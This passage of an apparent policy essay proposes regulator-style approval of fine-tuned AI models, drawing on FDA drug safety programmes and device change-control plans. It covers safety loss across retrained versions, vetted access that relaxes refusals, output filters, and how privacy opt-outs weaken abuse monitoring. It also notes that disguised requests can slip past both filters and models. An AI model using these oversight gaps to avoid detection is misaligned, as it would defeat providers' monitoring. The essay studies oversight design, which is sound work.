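The evidence that REMS programmes work is weak, partly because too little data was collected. *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data To Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety*, by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), covers the 199 programmes the FDA approved from 2008 to 2011. The inspector general evaluated 49 and found that only seven were meeting all their goals, according to BioCentury's *OIG questions effectiveness of REMS*. Many of the manufacturers' assessments were incomplete, so the other 42 may still have been useful. HHS OIG noted that the FDA could at the time ask manufacturers for specific data on effectiveness but could not require it.

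Studies of individual drugs are not very encouraging either. Fast-acting fentanyl products are meant for cancer patients who are already used to strong opioids, because the drugs can stop the breathing of people who are not. Their programme required certified prescribers and enrolled patients, but Rollman and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2019 that 35% to 55% of the patients who received these products were not used to opioids. For isotretinoin, Shin and colleagues (2011) compared the registry with the looser programme it replaced. Pregnancies during treatment fell from 3.1 to 2.7 per 1,000 courses, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the 2020 report *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*, the HHS inspector general also called the effectiveness of the opioid programmes uncertain.

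Restrictions can also keep a useful drug from people who need it. Clozapine often helps people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but it can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection. Its safety programme tied each prescription to blood test results in a central registry. Doctors and patients' groups complained that missing paperwork interrupted treatment and discouraged doctors from prescribing the drug. The FDA concluded that the programme was no longer necessary and that ending it would improve access. It ended the programme in June 2025 but kept the warning about white blood cell loss on the label.

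Given this record, a provider should make outcome data a condition of approval from the start, since a regulator that can only ask for data may not get it. The provider should also prefer limits that software enforces to limits that depend on training and signatures, like those in the fentanyl programme.

### Approving changes before they happen

REMS programmes are designed for products that stay the same, but the hospital group will want to retrain its model as codes and clinics change. Makers of AI-enabled medical devices have the same problem. They generally need new permission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which slows frequent improvements.

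In December 2022 Congress let the FDA authorise a set of future changes together with the device. The agency calls the document a predetermined change control plan, and its current advice is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

- A description of the changes. The maker lists a limited number of specific changes, and says how often it will make them and whether every device or only some sites will receive them.
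- A protocol for making them. The maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It fixes the test measures, the statistical methods and the pass marks in advance.
- An assessment of their impact. The maker compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers what all the changes would do together.

A change needs no new submission if the plan lists it and the maker follows the protocol. If the new version fails its tests and the maker cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, the maker must record the failure and leave the device unchanged. The FDA judges the maker's proposed limits for each device rather than setting a general pass mark, and the changes must generally keep the device within its approved use.

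The agency illustrates this with hypothetical software that warns nurses when a patient is becoming unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The maker can release the new version if it shows a significant reduction in false alarms and its ability to detect real emergencies stays within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. If the retrained software also turns out to predict emergencies before they begin, the maker cannot advertise that ability without a new submission, because the plan did not include a way of testing it. In another example, a maker needs a new submission because it makes a planned change but has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in its protocol.

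These plans are still fairly uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted them in 28 of the 168 AI-enabled devices authorised in 2024. The European Union's AI Act similarly exempts changes that a provider defined at the first assessment, but it doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out.

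### Heart scans and lung scans

Caption Health's software uses ultrasound images to estimate ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. The FDA authorised the company's plan for changing the software in February 2023. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* lists four permitted changes: training on more data, using additional views of the heart, improving how the software runs the algorithm, and making it faster.

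The main criterion limits the typical gap between the software's estimate and an expert's to 9.2 percentage points. In the original test, on scans from 186 patients, the gap was 7.2 points (95% interval 6.6 to 7.7). On that criterion alone, a new version with a gap of 8 points could replace the old one if the test was large enough. Like OpenAI's fixed thresholds, the limit allows the product to get worse as long as it stays above a minimum standard.

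The plan has stricter rules about test data. Each test set must contain a minimum share of new cases, and the company may use a set only a limited number of times for the same purpose. The company must also tell customers about each update and keep a version history in the manual.

An update to Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a form of lung scarring from chest scans, was instead tested by direct comparison with the authorised version. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the update, which added the patient's age, sex and lung function. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, with a preset margin of 10 percentage points. The new version detected 3.6 points more of the true cases (95% interval −1.2 to 9.1) and correctly cleared 1.4 points more of the other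 patients (−0.5 to 3.7), so it passed on both measures. When a patient's lung function is missing, the software uses the original version.

The 10-point margin was generous because the original version detected only 41% of true cases in this group, so an update could have detected nearly a quarter fewer and stayed within it. The company had also used the same patients to validate the original. This made the comparison fair, but a company that tests version after version on the same 300 people will gradually learn what works on them. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Fibresolve.

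### Approving a range of tunings

A fine-tuning service could approve a plan for the hospital group in the same way. The limits below are invented:

| Part of the plan | Allowed without a new application | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | The version named in the plan | Any other version |
| Training data | 10,000 to 50,000 notes from the group's hospitals, coded by its experts | Messages from patients, or notes coded by another model |
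| Training method | Example answers, up to five passes, with listed settings | Rewards, or the customer's own training program |
| Use | Diagnosis codes for staff behind a login | Answering patients' questions |
| Test results | Safety loss below the margin in every category, and a gain of at least 3 points after allowing for chance | Any change to the margins, the judge or the required gain |

The hospital could retrain every month without another review, but the provider would still test every version because safety varies between training runs. The provider would also have to correct for the number of versions it tests, as it would for repeated submissions.

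A provider could use one plan for many customers. When the FDA authorised Caption's software, it also created a new device type, which it wrote into its regulations in June 2026 (Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026)). Makers of later products can use a simpler route if their product is substantially equivalent to an authorised one and meets the listed requirements. A provider could likewise publish a standard plan for medical coding, and a hospital would only have to show that its fine-tuning fits the plan.

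### The released model as the fixed point

Monthly retraining could make biocreep much faster than it is in drug trials, unless the provider compares every version with the released model. Suppose the released model gives harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests, the hospital's first version does so for 2.5%, and each later monthly version adds half a percentage point. With a margin of 1 point and a large enough test, all 12 versions could pass if the provider compared each with the one before, and the rate would reach 8% by the end of the year. If the provider compared each version with the released model instead, the second would already be at the margin and would almost certainly fail.

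The law on medical devices has a similar safeguard. A competitor that wants to show its product is equivalent to a device with a change control plan must compare it with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. The agency also recommends that makers test each update against both the original and the latest version. For a tuned model, comparison with the latest version would reveal a sudden drop that was still within the total allowance. The comparator rule doesn't fully prevent gradual decline, because once the FDA clears a changed device in a later submission, that device can become a comparator too, and the decline can start again from there.

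The hospital should also train each new version from the released model rather than from last month's version, so that any damage to refusals does not carry over.

### Looser refusals for vetted users

OpenAI already runs programmes that relax some of its safeguards for vetted customers. Unlike in ordinary fine-tuning, the company chooses which refusals to loosen and for whom.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety, security and planned work. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use biology, knowledge that could be used for medicine or weapons. The models still block answers about weaponization, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse.

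OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets more specific terms for a related scheme. Applicants need a verifiable identity and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Customers may use the service only for the work in their approved application, such as developing vaccines. The terms also cover controls against misuse by insiders, including a named person who oversees access, and give customers 24 hours to report suspected misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for the life sciences, is available only to eligible institutions, and OpenAI asks applicants to show a clear public benefit.

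The cybersecurity programme also admits individuals. It began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added tiers for people who provide more proof that they defend computer systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Users in the basic tier meet fewer refusals when they study security, write defensive code or look for vulnerabilities responsibly (Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). Users in higher tiers could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused less and could take apart compiled software to look for malware, as SecurityBrief reported. OpenAI first offered that model to a small group of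 vetted security firms, organisations and researchers.

OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that the extra checks will not prevent all misuse. OpenAI's descriptions of the life-science programme give no figures for misuse, rejected applicants or research that the looser rules made possible. Outsiders therefore know who may apply and what the rules are, but can't tell whether vetting works, which was also a problem with REMS.

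Vetting would help less with the hospital group than with a virus laboratory. The laboratory needs answers that the released model refuses, so the risk depends directly on who the laboratory is and why it wants them. The hospital group doesn't need harmful answers, and its model becomes less safe as an accidental effect of training, so controls that stop the model from behaving harmfully as a result are more useful.

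### Controls on the hospital's model

The best control may be a limit on what the model can output. The hospital's model only has to produce diagnosis codes, so the provider could run a program that deletes any answer that isn't on the official list. Even a model that no longer refused any request could then do little harm through this service. This control works only for narrow tasks. If the hospital also wanted a written explanation for each code, the model could put a harmful answer in the explanation.

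The hospital could attach a scrambled employee number to every request, which would let the provider trace misuse to one person rather than the whole hospital, without learning anyone's name. OpenAI offers such identifiers for its newer models. It currently blocks identifiers over suspicious biological or chemical activity, and it can also delay a suspect answer while it runs more checks. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI warns it by email and cuts off its access to the model if the requests continue, usually after seven days. The customer has to prevent a blocked person from opening another account.

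A filter outside the model is useful because fine-tuning does not weaken it. The hospital's model receives 2 million queries a year, of which 2,000 are harmful requests. Without a filter, it answers 60 of these harmfully, and the released model would answer 40. If a filter stops 90% of harmful requests and its misses are random, only 6 harmful answers get through. If it also wrongly stops 0.1% of the other queries, the hospital would have to resubmit about 2,000 ordinary notes a year.

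But the filter's misses may not be random. If the 200 harmful requests it lets through are the cleverly disguised ones that also fool the model, they could produce all 60 harmful answers. The provider should therefore test the model without the filter to see what tuning did, and with the filter to see what users will encounter.

### Incidents and retesting

A provider could require customers to report misuse within a day, as OpenAI does for biology. These reports would catch dramatic failures, but not slow ones. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, the FDA's database of harm from medical devices misses gradual loss of performance because no single event has to be reported. A tuned model could also answer harmful requests for months without anyone complaining, because the people who made them got what they wanted.

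The provider has to retest an approved version on a schedule, even though its weights don't change, because people find new ways of disguising requests and the provider may change its filters. The provider should also send each new set of prompts to the released model, because a new trick may work equally well on both models.

Repeated tests make a harmless model more likely to fail at least once by chance. A test of 620 prompts with a 2-point margin passes a harmless model about 80% of the time. If the provider ran it every quarter and withdrew approval after any failure, a harmless model would have a 59% chance of losing its approval within a year. Pooling the results is better because four tests together halve the standard error, from about 0.8 points to 0.4. For a model with no measured loss, the upper bound on the loss would then be 0.7 points instead of 1.3. The provider should still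 look at new kinds of attack separately, because pooling would dilute their results with those from older prompts.

### Taking an approval back

Withdrawing a drug's approval can take years. The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on the condition that a further trial confirm its benefit. In 2019 the trial found no benefit, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal, and the drug kept its approval until April 2023.

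A provider that holds the weights can switch off a tuned model in minutes. The danger is more that it acts arbitrarily, or hesitates because the customer pays well. Triggers fixed in advance would make both harder:

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| One employee repeatedly sends harmful requests | Block that employee and ask the hospital to investigate |
| The hospital uses the model for something outside its approval | Suspend that use until the provider has reviewed it |
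| Pooled tests no longer rule out a loss as large as the margin | Tighten the filter and run a larger test within two weeks |
| Tests show that the loss exceeds the margin, or the model contributes to a serious injury | Revoke the approval |

The third row differs from the fourth because the evidence is uncertain and the hospital may have built its billing around the model. Revocation is also less disruptive if the hospital has another model to use. The FDA asks device makers whether they have a plan to roll back a bad update. If only the newest version is at fault, the hospital could go back to the last approved one. Otherwise, it could go back to the released model with the lookup tool.

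### When the underlying model retires

An approval should end when the provider retires the released model, because the benefit and risk were both measured against that model. Suppose the retired model gave harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests and coded 82% of notes correctly with the lookup tool, and its replacement scores 1% and 88%. The hospital's model still scores 3% and 90%. Its safety loss has doubled from 1 point to 2, and its gain has shrunk from 8 points to 2, although the model itself has not changed.

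There are practical reasons too. A provider is unlikely to keep looking for new weaknesses in a model it no longer offers, or to keep updating its filters for that model. The hospital also cannot move its tuning to the new model. LoRA's extra weights, for example, only work with the weights they were trained alongside. The hospital has to train again, and the result needs its own approval.

Some customers pay for dedicated capacity so they can keep using an old model. The provider should review these customers' approvals against the newest released model. Customers also need enough notice to tune and test a replacement while the old model still runs. If they don't get it, a provider would be tempted to extend old approvals without review.

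### What privacy promises do to monitoring

Hospitals, banks and law firms often choose a provider because it promises not to read or keep their data, but each such promise removes some of the evidence that monitoring depends on. OpenAI's standard terms for developers have let it keep requests and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but it has allowed some approved customers to opt out. If a hospital had opted out and a harmful answer was discovered two months later, the provider could not find out who had asked for it or whether the model had given similar answers before.

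The provider would also struggle to estimate how many harmful requests a model receives. The whole case for approving the hospital's model depended on that number being only about 2,000 a year.

A software filter can recover part of this without storing any notes. It can check each request as it arrives, then keep only the date, the category of harm and the scrambled employee number. With the filter above, the provider would count about 3,800 flagged requests a year, of which 1,800 would be harmful. The provider could not tell which ones were harmful, but hospital staff could review a random 50 each month and report how many were false alarms. This depends on the hospital's honesty, so an outside auditor who is allowed to see patient records should occasionally repeat the review.

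Testing is less affected, because the provider writes the harmful prompts itself and can run them without seeing patients' notes. It needs realistic notes to hide the prompts in, but these could be invented. A customer that wants complete secrecy could still have its model tested, but the provider would learn almost nothing about how people use it. Such a customer should get a narrower approval, perhaps one that permits only codes from the official list, because that limit works without monitoring.
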